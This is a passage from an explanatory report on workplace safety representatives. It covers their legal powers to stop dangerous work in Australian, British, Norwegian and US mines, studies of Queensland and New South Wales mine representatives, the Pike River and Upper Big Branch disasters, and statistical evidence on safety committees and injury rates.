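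About a third of the representatives had less than one paid hour a week for the role, which leaves little time for long disputes over problems such as ventilation. Representatives who did more research and spent more time with workers and managers attempted more changes, including expensive ones, and reported more success. The respondents chose to take part and judged their own results, and 88% were in unionised workplaces, so representatives elsewhere may well achieve less. Cooperative managers may also have made the more active representatives' work easier.

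A representative also needs to understand the information the employer hands over. An employer may meet every duty to inform by providing a ventilation survey that is useless to a representative who can't tell whether the measurements were taken in the right place. HSE suggests inviting company engineers and other specialists to committee meetings, but they work for the employer. HSE's guidance also allows representatives to bring in their own technical advisers if the employer has agreed in advance.

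Australian representatives can ask anyone for assistance, and the employer must let that person into the workplace unless there are reasonable grounds for refusal. The employer doesn't have to pay for the assistance, so a representative with a strong union may be able to get an engineer's opinion, while others have to find a volunteer or do the reading themselves. In the Ontario survey, 23% of representatives spent at least two hours a week on their own research.

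Safe Work Australia acknowledges that complex disputes can last for months or years, because inspectors can enforce the law but have no general power to decide who is right. Giving them that power could take them away from inspection and enforcement. Queensland has instead allowed parties to take disputes to its industrial commission since 2018. At first they had to ask for an inspector beforehand, but a 2022 review found that this caused confusion, and the state later dropped the requirement.

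South Australia opened a similar route in September 2024 and New South Wales in October 2025. In March 2026 Safe Work Australia was consulting on whether to add Queensland's approach to the model law. A tribunal can impose a final decision, but it needs enough staff to act quickly, especially in disputes over stopped work. The business loses money during the stoppage, and people may be hurt if work restarts before anyone has dealt with the danger.

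## Powers to stop dangerous work

A provisional improvement notice gives an employer at least eight days to fix a breach of safety law, and a request for review suspends the notice. That is too slow for a crew under a cracking roof, so the law in many countries lets people other than managers stop work. A worker can usually refuse a dangerous task. In some countries, a safety representative can also halt work for colleagues, and in Queensland's coal mines a union's industry representative can close an entire mine. These powers differ in how serious the danger must be and in who decides when work can start again.

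### Refusing a task

Under Safe Work Australia's model Act, workers can stop or refuse to start work if they have a reasonable concern that it would expose them to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. They must tell the employer as soon as they can and stay available for other suitable work. If the two sides disagree, either can ask for an inspector.

Queensland coal miners come under a separate Act, and to stop work they need only believe that they are in immediate personal danger. But a miner who is able and competent to remove the danger must do so. Otherwise, the miner must take reasonable steps to protect others from immediate danger and report the problem to a supervisor.

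A refusal protects only the person who refuses, because a manager can send somebody else to do the job. The Queensland Act allows this, but the manager must tell the second miner that the first one refused because of a serious danger. Failing to do so carries a fine of up to 200 penalty units, as does disadvantaging the miner who refused.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who leave their workplace because of a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent, and which they couldn't reasonably be expected to avert. The protection works mainly after the event. If the employer punishes them for leaving, they can take the case to an employment tribunal, which may not hear it for months.

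### Halting work for others

Norway's Working Environment Act lets a safety representative halt work when employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert it. The representative can stop only as much work as the danger requires and must tell the employer without delay. Work stays halted until the labour inspectorate decides whether it can continue. The representative isn't liable for the employer's losses, even if the inspectorate finds that the work was safe.

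In Australia, a safety representative can direct workers to cease work if the representative has a reasonable concern about a serious and imminent risk, the same test that applies when a single worker refuses work. The representative must have completed the required training and can direct only members of their own work group. Before giving the direction, the representative must consult the employer and try to settle the matter, unless the danger is too urgent. Either side can then ask an inspector to help resolve it.

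A safety representative can direct workers to cease work only if there is an urgent danger, whether or not anyone has broken a rule, whereas a provisional improvement notice requires a breach of the law but no urgency.

British safety representatives cannot order dangerous work to stop or order colleagues to leave. They can urge a manager to stop the work and contact an inspector, who can issue a prohibition notice if there is a risk of serious injury. A representative who tells colleagues to leave may have some protection under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers appropriate steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger. But the colleagues would be using their own right to leave, and the employer could tell them to stay.

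In the United States, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act lets a miners' representative demand an immediate government inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a violation or an imminent danger. The demand must be written and signed, but the mine operator's copy omits the names of the people making the demand. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area.

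The American arrangement avoids the objection that a worker representative shouldn't make decisions about production, because a government inspector makes those decisions. But miners remain exposed to the danger until the inspector arrives, unless they leave on their own or managers pull them out.

### Methane in a Queensland mine

Methane can explode when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air. Queensland's coal mining regulations treat part of an underground mine as dangerous when methane reaches 2.5%, and everyone exposed to the danger must then withdraw. Suppose methane in one section has risen from 1% to 2% since the start of a shift and is still rising.

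Nobody has to wait for the gas to reach 2.5%. A miner in the section can leave at once if they believe they are in immediate personal danger. The site representative can stop the work under section 101 of Queensland's coal mining Act. If they reasonably believe the danger is immediate, they can stop the work themselves or require the supervisor to stop it, and report in writing afterwards. If it is less urgent, they can order a suspension by giving the mine's senior manager a written report with reasons. The rising gas readings would probably justify either course. In both cases, an inspector and an industry representative must receive a copy of the report.

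Under section 163, an industry representative can act on a weaker suspicion and needs only to believe that a risk is at an unacceptable level or may reach one. The representative can suspend work in that section of the mine or in the whole mine. The directive can be oral at first, but the representative must confirm it in writing and give the grounds for it. Besides the gas readings, the evidence might include the mine's trigger action response plan, which sets out what people must do when readings reach certain levels. Government inspectors can also suspend work on these grounds.

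Managers may also have to clear the section before methane reaches 2.5%. Under section 273, a mine counts as dangerous if it has failed to maintain the controls in its plan for a major hazard. If the gas plan depends on a fan and the fan breaks down, people exposed to the danger must leave, even if methane is below 2.5%. A competent person then assesses the danger, and a few others may go back in to fix the problem if they take suitable precautions. The rest of the crew must wait until the risk is acceptable.

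The rules for restarting work depend on which representative ordered it to stop. If the site representative gave the order, the senior manager must not restart work until the risk is acceptable, but the Act doesn't require the representative to agree that it is. On the wording of the Act, a manager who thinks the representative was wrong can restart work and risk a fine of up to 200 penalty units. The formal review procedure doesn't apply, because it covers only directives from inspectors, other inspection officials and industry representatives. An inspector who has seen the report could still intervene.

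An industry representative's directive is much harder to get around. It stands until the representative or an inspector withdraws it, or the chief inspector changes it or sets it aside. Anyone who disobeys it faces a fine of up to 800 penalty units or two years in prison. The mine normally has seven days to apply for a review. The chief inspector then has up to a week to check the application, two weeks to decide and another week to notify the mine, which can then appeal. A court can put most directives on hold during a review, but not a suspension. A mistaken closure could last weeks unless an inspector withdraws the directive sooner.

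The company also has limited room to object on grounds of cost. Queensland's Court of Appeal considered this in a case about using heavy mining equipment during severe lightning at the Peak Downs mine. According to Gadens, the law firm that acted for the chief inspector, the court ruled that the cost of safety measures is irrelevant to whether a risk is within acceptable limits, which depends on how likely an injury or illness is and how severe it would be.

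Representatives have used these powers in cases much like the methane example. At one underground mine, gas readings exceeded the limits in the response plan for the area where miners were cutting coal. That morning, the mine wrote a new plan with different triggers for evacuation and briefed the workforce on it. An industry representative compared the two plans, found that carbon monoxide and hydrogen were still above the original limits, and had everyone withdrawn from the mine. The case is in the records that Walters and colleagues examined for their union-funded study.

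### How often representatives stop work

In the same union-funded study, which provides the most detailed counts, Walters and colleagues found that 24 of the industry representatives' reports (5%) mentioned a suspension. Most of these suspensions covered one area or type of equipment, and only six closed a whole mine. Ten of the government inspectors' reports (2%) mentioned a suspension.

Site representatives mentioned suspensions in three reports, all from the same mine. The researchers had only about 50 reports by site representatives, too few to infer much about how often the representatives stopped work. One representative told the researchers that he had stopped work about four times in eight years.

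The union also did its own count across every coal mine in Queensland and found 80 suspension notices between the introduction of the 1999 Act and 2013. The state has about 40 coal mines, so this is roughly one notice per mine every six years.

Nearly all the suspensions by industry representatives in the study concerned hazards that commonly kill miners. The exception concerned one mine's fitness-for-work rules, which cover matters such as fatigue, drugs and alcohol.

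It is less clear how often the inspectorate overturned these decisions. In a 2013 submission, the union said that inspectors had upheld most of the suspensions that companies challenged or replaced them with orders to fix the problem while work continued. The union argued that the replacements weren't really defeats, because representatives would have ordered repairs themselves if the law had let them.

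Under Section 163, inspectors can still order a specific repair, but industry representatives can only suspend work. A representative who wants a ventilation fault corrected must therefore persuade the manager, call an inspector or suspend work. However, an inspector who lets work continue during repairs disagrees with the representative about whether it needed to stop, even if they agree about the hazard.

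Stopping work can also create a danger. On 9 February 2011, an industry representative ordered a mine not to restart a conveyor that was partly under water until someone could inspect the belt and rollers properly. A senior inspector agreed with the order. But without the conveyor the mine couldn't cut coal at its longwall, a long coal face where hydraulic supports hold up the roof, and the load on the supports was increasing. The inspector decided that keeping the longwall still was more dangerous than running the conveyor, so he let the conveyor run, with a person watching at each end of the water, until the longwall reached stable ground. The mine then had to stop the conveyor and comply with the original order.

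Walters and colleagues found no sign that inspectors thought any of the work suspensions referred to them were irresponsible. This is some evidence against widespread misuse, but there were few suspensions to judge, and the union both funded the study and supplied the records.

### The dispute over "unacceptable" risk

Queensland's mining companies have objected less to stopping work in an emergency than to the lower threshold that applies to industry representatives. Caruana's *Pike report draws attention to Qld safety roles* describes how the Queensland Resources Council used the 2012 findings of New Zealand's royal commission on the Pike River explosion to argue for a change in the law. The commission had recommended that New Zealand follow Queensland's model, but according to the council it had specifically rejected letting union representatives suspend work because of "an unacceptable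 level of risk". In the council's account, these representatives should be able to suspend work only when workers were in immediate danger, and should take other concerns to an inspector.

Stephen Smyth, a district president of the miners' union, replied that this would turn the representatives into "toothless tigers". He also said that they would have to go through a layer of bureaucracy before closing a mine that put workers in immediate danger. But under the proposal as the council described it, they would have kept the power to act on immediate danger and lost the power to act on dangers that develop more slowly.

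In their union-funded study, Walters and colleagues recorded a case in which an industry representative suspended all work at a mine because too few members of its emergency team were trained to use breathing apparatus. Another representative stopped all underground work because the mine's two entrances were not properly separated, so a single event could have blocked both. Neither fault would hurt anybody on an ordinary day, and a manager could fairly have denied that there was an immediate danger. But if the representatives had needed to wait for one, it would have been too late to train a rescue team or separate the entrances.

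The council could answer that such problems leave time to call an inspector, who has the same power to suspend work and doesn't work for a union. The strength of that answer depends on how quickly an inspector comes and whether the inspector is willing to close a mine before anything has gone wrong. American miners have to rely on a similar arrangement. In Queensland, a union representative can act first and the chief inspector can correct any mistake later, but the company bears the cost until then.

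The union's use of the power explains some of the companies' concern. In its 2013 submission, the union said that representatives were increasingly issuing directives about mines' safety management systems. It added that only one of the major coal companies had seriously questioned the content of these directives, and that objections had been rare until shortly before then.

In a later dispute, industry representatives issued a directive to Queensland's underground coal mines on 22 December, after new cases of black lung, a disease miners get from breathing coal dust. The Resources Council called the directive an "ill-conceived threat" to shut down all the mines three days before Christmas, according to Mining Monthly's *QRC defends Queensland coal dust management standards*. The council also said the directive was unlikely to affect mines that complied with the law. Black lung takes years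 to develop, so representatives who could stop work only for immediate danger could hardly ever stop it over dust.

As of July 2026, the council had not obtained the change it wanted. The power has moved from section 167 of the Act to section 163, but industry representatives can still suspend work when a risk is unacceptable or may become so. This power is broader than that of government inspection officers, who have fewer powers than full inspectors and can suspend work only when the risk is already unacceptable.

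### Company stop-work schemes

Many companies in hazardous industries have a "stop-work authority" policy. Every worker, often including contractors, may stop any job they think is unsafe, and the company promises that nobody will punish them for it. Such a policy can cover more people and more situations than the law does. The worker doesn't need to find a representative or satisfy a legal test, and can stop a colleague's job as well as their own.

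The company writes the stop-work policy, judges whether a stoppage was reasonable and decides when work resumes. The policy doesn't provide an elected representative to take up a worker's objection, though the workplace may have one anyway. It also gives no outside body the power to keep the job stopped. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority before the 2010 blowout.

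Weber and colleagues studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping work for safety in a 2018 *Safety Science* paper. Its title, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*, points to the pressure to finish the job, which remains even when workers have permission to stop. A worker who stops may also hold up the rest of the crew.

Evidence from mines suggests that fear is another reason, even where the law protects people who speak up. The evidence includes the reassignments that metal miners described to Quinlan and colleagues in union-funded interviews. In the Queensland records, about 15% of workers' complaints to representatives concerned intimidation, harassment, bullying or assault over reporting a safety concern, though many of these complaints came from a single mine.

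One industry representative in Queensland described a call about a man working 80 hours a week on his company's instructions. The caller wouldn't name the company, so the representative couldn't do anything. Walters and colleagues found that contract workers were especially likely to want to remain anonymous. Someone who won't name their employer over the telephone seems unlikely to stop a job in front of a supervisor. A company policy may work well for people who trust their managers, but a promise from those managers is unlikely to reassure people who don't.

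With an elected representative, the worker who notices a danger doesn't have to be the one who stops the job. The worker can mention the problem privately, and the representative can check it and order the work to stop. The representative then takes the risk of reprisal, but has more legal protection than the worker and, at many mines, a union's support.

### Whether a rarely used power works as a threat

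Supporters of stop-work powers argue that representatives seldom need to use them because managers know they can. Representatives in Queensland told Walters and colleagues much the same. One site representative said managers nearly always agreed to fix a problem or gave him a plan for doing so, and that he stopped the work if they didn't follow the plan. Another had occasionally told managers the pit would stay closed until they did something correctly, and said they had always fixed it within the hour.

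In one case in the records, an industry representative at an open-cut mine was dissatisfied with a haul road's width, slope and dust. He asked the mine to stop all operations so that they could discuss the problems and survey the road, and warned that he would otherwise issue a directive. The manager chose to stop work without a formal suspension, so counts of suspensions miss some of the power's effects.

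But representatives may also rarely use a power because they are afraid to. There is some reason to suspect this in the metal mines of New South Wales, where trained representatives can direct colleagues to stop dangerous work. Miners interviewed for a union-funded study by Quinlan and colleagues still described serious problems that lasted for years. Some representatives lacked the training to use the power, but for the rest, the legal power was apparently not enough to make managers respond.

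The number of suspensions cannot show which explanation is right, because it would be low under either. It would be more useful to know what happened to the hazards that representatives raised without stopping work. If the threat of a suspension works, managers would fix serious hazards quickly, and most stoppages would follow a request that a manager ignored. If representatives are afraid to stop work, the same hazards would keep appearing in their reports without a repair or a stoppage. Researchers might be able to check this using Queensland's inspection reports and mine records, which include dates, hazards and the action taken.

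In Australia, safety representatives can direct others to stop work only after they complete their training. Comparing representatives before and after training would therefore also help show whether the threat of a stoppage leads to faster responses. But training also makes people better at recognising hazards and arguing with managers, so a faster response wouldn't prove that the threat caused it.

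A change in the law would provide a better test. If Queensland adopted the Resources Council's proposal, industry representatives would lose the power to suspend work over slower dangers but keep it for immediate ones. Researchers could then compare how quickly the same mines dealt with each kind of danger before and after the change. If the threat of suspension had been making mines act faster, repairs to things like escape routes should slow down, while responses to a sudden rise in methane should take about as long as before.

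## What representatives do in coal and metal mines

Mine safety representatives spend very little of their time suspending work and far more on inspections, accident reports, safety documents and colleagues' complaints. The most detailed evidence about this everyday work comes from Queensland's coal mines, where representatives and government inspectors both write up their inspections.

Walters and colleagues studied 1,165 of these reports from 12 open-cut and seven underground mines. The reports run from 1984 to May 2013, but more than three-quarters were written after the state's 1999 mining Act. The researchers also interviewed 18 site representatives, five current or former industry representatives and a senior government inspector.

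The miners' union funded the study, supplied the reports and gave the researchers access to the people they interviewed. Government inspectors wrote about half of the reports and industry representatives wrote most of the rest. Only about 50 came from site representatives. No mine manager took part, so the evidence about managers comes from other people's accounts. The researchers acknowledge this and say later studies should include managers and ordinary miners.

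### Inspections and complaints

The researchers listed dangers that commonly kill miners, such as explosions, floods, rock falls and moving machinery. Of the reports on site visits, 94% mentioned at least one of these dangers, and the proportion was similar for representatives and inspectors. This suggests that representatives didn't spend their inspections on trivial faults. But anyone walking through a mine would probably come across dangerous machinery, so the figure is weak evidence that the inspections were good.

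The reports differ more in how each group carried out inspections, as these figures from Walters and colleagues show. The first three rows cover site visits only.

| Share of reports that mention | Industry representatives | Government inspectors | Site representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to managers | about 80% | over 90% | 30% |
| Checking that practice matched the mine's documents | 12% | 4% | 2% |
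| Looking at training documents | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| A formal notice other than a suspension | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| A suspension of work | 5% | 2% | 6% |

Industry representatives were three times as likely as inspectors to record whether people worked as the mine's documents described. A miner's experience should help most with this sort of check, because a procedure can satisfy the law even if nobody follows it. Both kinds of representative also talked to workers more often than inspectors did. Site representatives concentrated on equipment and work areas. They may have had less need to read documents or arrange meetings, since they already knew the mine.

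Documents could still matter a great deal to a site representative. One worked at an open-cut mine that used radar to monitor the high wall, the steep rock face at the side of the pit. The radar could detect a movement of a few millimetres and give people time to get out. When the radar was out of use, he refused to let anyone into the pit, because the risk assessment that allowed work there depended on it. Years later, an inspector described a mine where the high wall collapsed within about three days of the radar being removed for maintenance.

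About 17% of the representatives' reports mentioned complaints from workers, most often about a failure to follow a procedure (22% of complaints) or faulty equipment (17%). The true number of complaints was probably much higher. One site representative said that colleagues raised something with him every day, and another had three or four people waiting to talk to him at dinner. Some miners preferred to speak away from the mine for fear that a supervisor would see them complain.

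### Arguments over near misses

Queensland's coal mines must report "high potential incidents" to the site representatives, the industry representatives and the inspectorate. These are events that seriously harm someone or could have done so. An unreported incident is unlikely to be properly investigated, though a company may find reporting inconvenient if nobody was hurt.

The full report by Walters and colleagues describes a case in which a coal-cutting machine at an underground mine broke into a borehole used to drain methane. An industry representative went to investigate and learned that something similar had happened before in the same part of the mine, releasing methane at a concentration above 5%, which is enough to explode. The supervisors on shift during the earlier incident hadn't classed it as a high potential incident. The representative wrote that investigating it at the time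 might have prevented the second one.

At another mine, a light vehicle rolled over and the senior manager decided that he didn't have to report it. He had issued his own guide to reportable incidents, which left out part of the definition in the Act. The industry representative disagreed, and inspectors usually took the representatives' side in such disputes. The inspectorate also required managers from some mines to attend meetings about their failure to report.

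Industry and site representatives mentioned helping with investigations or related matters in 85 of their reports. Of these reports, 27 involved vehicles, 22 fire or explosion, and 18 rock falls. The company usually investigated and the representatives reviewed its findings. Whether a site representative could visit the scene depended on the managers. One had worked at mines during investigations into four deaths. He said that managers cooperated in three of the investigations but kept him away from the fourth, he thought because they expected him to blame them.

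### How managers and inspectors responded

Industry representatives issued 37 formal notices other than suspensions, and 15 of the 19 mines received at least one. In most of these notices, they cited a particular fault as evidence that something was wrong with the mine's safety management system. For example, an industry representative found contractors working under their own safety procedures while permanent staff followed the mine's. He gave the senior manager a month to deal with it. In another notice, a representative criticised a mine's control of breathable dust, partly because the mine had not adjusted the exposure limit for shifts longer than eight hours.

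The reports are much better at recording what representatives asked for than what happened next. Some representatives said that managers listened to them and gave them an office, a computer and access to the safety system. Managers at some mines also liked to mention the site representative's involvement when they explained a decision to the workforce. This could reassure workers, but it might also help persuade them to accept a decision that was really the manager's.

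Others had a harder time. One site representative got one day a month for the role and spent another five to ten hours a week of his own time on it, without telling his wife. A second had been an extra member of his crew until the mine made him one of the regular members. The mine hadn't refused him time off, but if he left to inspect something, the crew was a person short and couldn't cut coal.

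Some managers avoided the representatives by choosing other workers to consult about new procedures. Managers also changed often, so a representative could spend months winning a senior manager's trust and then have to start again with a replacement who knew neither the mine nor the law. Several representatives complained that company safety staff rarely left their paperwork to see the mine, and one said that his employer had moved most of them to Brisbane.

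The senior inspector whom Walters and colleagues interviewed was far more positive about the role. He said that industry representatives had achieved a great deal and that theirs was "a role that needs to exist". But only about a third of the inspectors' reports on site visits recorded that a site representative was present. Even between 2009 and 2013, just over half didn't record whether one was present or available. The mine's senior manager was legally required to tell the representative about a visit, and inspectors were supposed to check that this had happened.

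One site representative said his managers always told him about inspectors' visits on his days off. In another case, a manager told a visiting industry representative that the site representative wasn't at work. The industry representative had already been in touch with the site representative and knew he was at work.

Representatives had their own doubts about inspectors, many of whom had been mine managers. Some inspectors moved back and forth between the companies and the inspectorate. Experienced representatives still tended to find them helpful, especially on technical and legal questions.

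### Keeping safety apart from pay disputes

Queensland's coal companies and the miners' union had been fighting for years over contract labour, redundancies and individual employment agreements. Safety representatives belonged to one side of this conflict, but the law allowed them to use their powers only for safety. They expected companies to punish them quickly if they broke this rule. One representative told Walters and colleagues, "There's 'safety', there's 'industrial'", where "industrial" is the miners' word for disputes over pay and conditions.

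Site representatives therefore referred pay, rosters and similar matters to the union's ordinary officials at the mine, and left compensation for injured miners to the union's specialists. Many problems involved both safety and other matters, so the site representatives handled the safety part and the other officials handled the rest. They coordinated at meetings of the union's local branch, often with advice from an industry representative.

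An industry representative reported on a mine that had dismissed some of the supervisors who check underground areas for gas and other explosion risks. The senior manager called it a business decision. The representative replied that business decisions weren't his concern, but that having fewer of these supervisors changed the mine's safety system, so he expected the mine to assess the risks as it would for a change in ventilation. He deliberately did not ask the mine to rehire anyone.

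The approach has drawbacks. Walters and colleagues contrast Queensland's representatives with effective representatives studied in Canada, who often took a broad view of health at work and challenged changes in how companies organised work. Queensland's representatives left many such changes to other union officials. A company might also doubt that the separation was real, since the same union was pursuing both parts of a problem. Still, the approach gave managers who disliked the union a specific safety question to answer. A former industry representative said that companies had challenged him before government inspectors each time he closed a mine, and had never made a case against him. This is his own account, but it is consistent with the records, which contain no finding of misuse.

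### Coal and metal mines in New South Wales

New South Wales seems to offer a natural comparison because its coal mines kept both industry and site representatives, while its metal mines lost the industry representatives in 2004 and the site representatives in 2013. Quinlan and colleagues compared the two sectors in a union-funded study of March 2026. They used the regulator's incident and enforcement data from 2004 onwards, reports on serious incidents, and interviews with 48 people in five mining districts.

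Metal mining did worse than coal on most of what the researchers examined. The five-year rolling average of its serious injury rate had followed a less favourable trend than coal's. The researchers also looked for ten failings that often precede deaths in mines, including ignored warnings and poor risk assessment. This work built on a doctoral thesis by team member Heather Jackson, which covered 51 serious incidents across the two sectors. The same failings kept recurring in metal mines.

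They then asked miners to fill in a form assessing an incident they knew of against the same ten failings. More than 40 forms came back, and metal mines again did worse. But the miners chose the incidents and judged what had gone wrong, and 15 of the forms came from people at a conference for coal mines' site representatives. The forms are useful for learning what miners think causes accidents, but they can't establish which sector is safer.

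In the interviews, metal miners' representatives said they couldn't recall ever being told about an inspector's visit, although the law requires this unless the visit is unannounced. Coal miners described close and constructive relations with inspectors. People in both sectors said companies had failed to report serious incidents or had classed them as less serious than they were, and metal miners described more severe and widespread cases. Both groups feared reprisals, but coal miners were less afraid than metal miners.

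The coal miners' good relations with inspectors may be partly due to the industry representatives, who deal with the inspectorate regularly. But the Queensland records give reason for caution. Coal mines there had both kinds of representative, and inspectors still often failed to record whether the site representative was present.

This evidence cannot show how much of the difference between the sectors is due to representation. The sectors have different hazards, such as methane in coal mines and lead in metal mines, and different companies and unions. The state also changed its approach to enforcement after a 2005 review of mine safety, and the regulator later increased its planned visits to mines. Some of its inspection campaigns covered only one sector. Its reports on these campaigns have become less specific over the past five years, which makes them harder to compare.

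Incident figures can also mislead because strong representatives may persuade managers to report more near misses, which can make a mine appear more dangerous after representation improves. Quinlan and colleagues think coal's representatives probably do improve reporting. This would make coal look worse than it is, so it can't explain metal mining's poorer record, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. The interviews can't settle the matter either, because the unions found the participants and the researchers don't claim they were a representative sample.

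A more informative comparison would include Queensland's metal mines, which kept their industry representatives, because the mines being compared would be more alike. If losing these representatives made New South Wales's metal mines more dangerous, their safety record should have worsened relative to Queensland's metal mines after 2004, and perhaps again after 2013. However, the two states also changed other rules during this period, and there may be too few deaths to detect a difference.

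Quinlan and colleagues also make an economic case for bringing industry representatives back to metal mines. They estimate that a serious injury or disease claim costs more than A$120,000 and a death more than A$5 million, so a representative who prevented three serious injuries or one death a year would be worth the cost. That is a low threshold, but the calculation doesn't show that a representative would meet it.

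### A study that the union did not fund

The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a British body for safety professionals, funded a wider study of miners' representation, published in 2018. The study covered coal mines in Australia, Britain, Canada, India and Indonesia. For the Australian part, the researchers returned to Queensland and also interviewed representatives and observed their training in New South Wales.

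The New South Wales representatives had similar motives to those in the earlier Queensland study. Many had seen colleagues killed, injured or made ill by their work, and wanted to prevent it. Several expected to stay in the role much longer than the senior managers they dealt with. Joint safety committees were common in New South Wales coal mines, where site representatives usually sat on them, but less common in Queensland.

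This study's funding source makes it a useful check on the other two, but it is not independent of them because Walters and Quinlan worked on all three. The researchers had examined inspection records in Queensland but lacked the resources to do the same in New South Wales. Quinlan and colleagues say the interviews suggest the New South Wales records would have led to similar conclusions, which is plausible but still a guess.

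### Warnings at Pike River and Upper Big Branch

Two coal mine explosions in 2010 each killed 29 men. In both cases, people in the mine had known about a danger, but nobody had stopped work.

The royal commission on the Pike River mine disaster in New Zealand counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the November explosion, and another 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels. The reports continued until the morning of the explosion. The company was under financial pressure to produce coal, and it carried on mining.

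The commission recommended stronger worker participation, which New Zealand then wrote into its new mining law. Michael Quinlan, the lead researcher on the New South Wales study, sat on the expert group that oversaw that law, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

Pike River's managers had the information they needed, because people had already measured the gas and recorded the results. An industry representative with Queensland's powers could have read the same reports and closed the mine, but might not have arrived in time. Queensland has at most three industry representatives for about 40 coal mines, and Walters and colleagues thought the representatives were overworked and a fourth was needed. A site representative would have been there every day, but would also have worked for the company, which wanted to mine the coal.

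The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which exploded in April 2010, belonged to Massey Energy and had no union. US federal investigators found that managers had intimidated miners and told them they could lose their jobs for raising safety concerns. The federal inspectorate had received no complaints about conditions underground for about four years, although miners could complain anonymously. A relative of one foreman who died told a congressional hearing that managers had threatened to fire the foreman if he stopped production because of poor ventilation.

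Under American law, any two of the miners could have designated a representative, who could have demanded a government inspection, but somebody had to be willing to go first. Investigators also found that the company recorded some hazards in an internal book and left them out of the official one that miners and inspectors could read. When inspectors arrived, staff at the entrance warned people underground. A representative with a right to see the official records could have learned that they were incomplete only from colleagues or by going underground.

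These two cases show that a worker's report or a legal right to complain can be useless if managers want to keep producing and nobody else can act. They can't show that representatives prevent disasters, because other mines may have had similar warnings and no explosion, and nobody investigates those mines as thoroughly.

Governments have also drawn different lessons from such events. After a rock fall killed a miner and trapped two others at Beaconsfield, Tasmania, in 2006, a parliamentary committee considering the state's mine safety rules decided that unions could promote safety but "do not have a role as a regulator of the industry". Quinlan later audited Tasmania's mine inspectorate and recommended that the state follow New Zealand instead. According to Quinlan and colleagues, the changes Tasmania made barely strengthened worker representation.

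### Conditions for effective representation

Walters and colleagues' union-funded study reviewed earlier research across many industries, which found that representatives achieve more when they have some combination of clear legal powers, union support, good training, a willing inspectorate and managers committed to the arrangement. Queensland's coal mines had the first three, at least where the union was strong, but the inspectorate's willingness and managers' commitment varied.

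Representatives' legal powers were useful mainly because they knew the law in detail. The union gave each of them a thick volume of mining law that they called "The Bible", and experienced representatives often claimed to know it better than their managers. New representatives found it daunting. One said he had known nothing about the legislation until he attended the union's annual training conference.

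The conferences also let representatives compare mines. Some got practical ideas, such as a device for picking up the cables of shuttle cars, the vehicles that carry coal from the face. Inspectors also attended, so representatives could question them without mine managers present. Most employers let representatives attend but gave them little or no training themselves, even on new machinery.

A mine can have representatives in name and still fail to meet these conditions. In Tasmania, Quinlan found site representatives who couldn't get training because their mines had never properly appointed them under the law.

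Management commitment is the most disputed condition. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair, who also studied Australian mines, argued that hostility between companies and unions had created mistrust, which undermined cooperation on safety. They thought the mistrust helped explain why Queensland's injury and death rates stopped improving some years after the 1999 Act. If they are right, representatives can do little until relations improve.

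Walters and colleagues disagreed. In their view, representatives facing hostile managers adapted and could still get serious hazards fixed. They relied on the letter of the law, kept out of pay disputes and called on an industry representative when a manager refused to listen. The researchers accept that these representatives would have achieved more with friendlier managers, but argue that workers need representatives most where they can't trust the company.

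The injury figures don't show which of these views is right. Rates fell after 1999 and then levelled off, and Walters and colleagues thought it more likely than not that representatives had contributed to the fall. But Queensland's miners have had representatives since 1915, and the 1999 Act largely repeated the older rules about them, so its new requirements for managing risk are a more obvious explanation for the fall. The levelling off could also have many causes, including the growing use of contractors.

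The interviews and records show that representatives could identify dangers and stop work even in mines whose managers disliked them, so management commitment isn't always necessary for this work. But hostile managers controlled much of what representatives needed day to day, including time for the role, an office and notice of an inspector's visit. These managers could make the job miserable without provably breaking the law.

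The study also has much more evidence about hostile managers facing a strong union than about those facing a weak one. The researchers matched site representatives from 13 mines to the inspection records. The union estimated that at least 98% of workers were members at ten of these mines, and its lowest estimate was 30%. Across Australian coal mining, however, union membership fell from 75.5% of workers in 2001 to 39.8% in 2013. Most of the representatives whose role survived a hostile employer therefore had far more union support than a typical coal miner would have had by the end of the study.

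## Whether injuries and deaths fall: the statistical evidence

Queensland's inspection reports describe hazards that representatives found and mines they closed, but they don't show how many people would otherwise have been hurt. To estimate that, researchers compare injury rates at workplaces with and without some form of worker representation. The best-known result, that union safety committees halve injuries in British factories, is also one of the least reliable. A later study of American coal mines is much stronger, but it measures the effect of unions, which do much more than support safety representatives.

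### The claim that union committees halve injuries

The claim comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995). The researchers analysed only 432 private manufacturing sites from a 1990 survey of British workplaces with at least 25 employees. The survey was the first in its series to include questions about injuries, and it excluded deep coal mines.

The researchers sorted the sites into eight groups. Sites in six of the groups had a joint committee. These six groups differed in whether the committee dealt only with safety or with other matters too, and in whether unions had chosen all, some or none of its employee members. Sites in the seventh group had a worker representative but no committee. At the 67 sites in the eighth group, managers dealt with safety without any formal consultation. The researchers compared each of the other groups with this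 one.

The researchers used a regression, which estimates how injuries vary with one feature of a workplace while holding others constant. They used it to predict the logarithm of the odds of injury from the type of arrangement, the size of the site, its industry and region, and the shares of manual workers, women and union members. Many sites had reported no injuries that year, and zero has no logarithm, so they applied a standard correction.

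Sites where managers acted alone had an estimated 10.6 serious injuries a year per 1,000 employees, and sites where unions had chosen all the employee members of a safety-only committee had 5.7 fewer. The coefficient for the sites with these committees was −0.730, with a standard error of 0.261. Because serious injuries are rare, this means their injury rate was roughly 0.48 (e^−0.730) times the rate where managers acted alone, or about 52% lower. The 95% interval (the usual range for uncertainty due to chance) is about 20% to 71% lower.

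Workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members did almost as well, with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000. Those where unions chose some of the members had 3.4 fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance. These figures gave little reason to think that union appointment was the important factor. Reilly and colleagues used them to argue that the law should require committees in non-union workplaces too.

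### Why the result didn't hold up

In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey. They had to guess how the earlier researchers had classified some sites, but their 436 sites closely matched the original sample on most measures.

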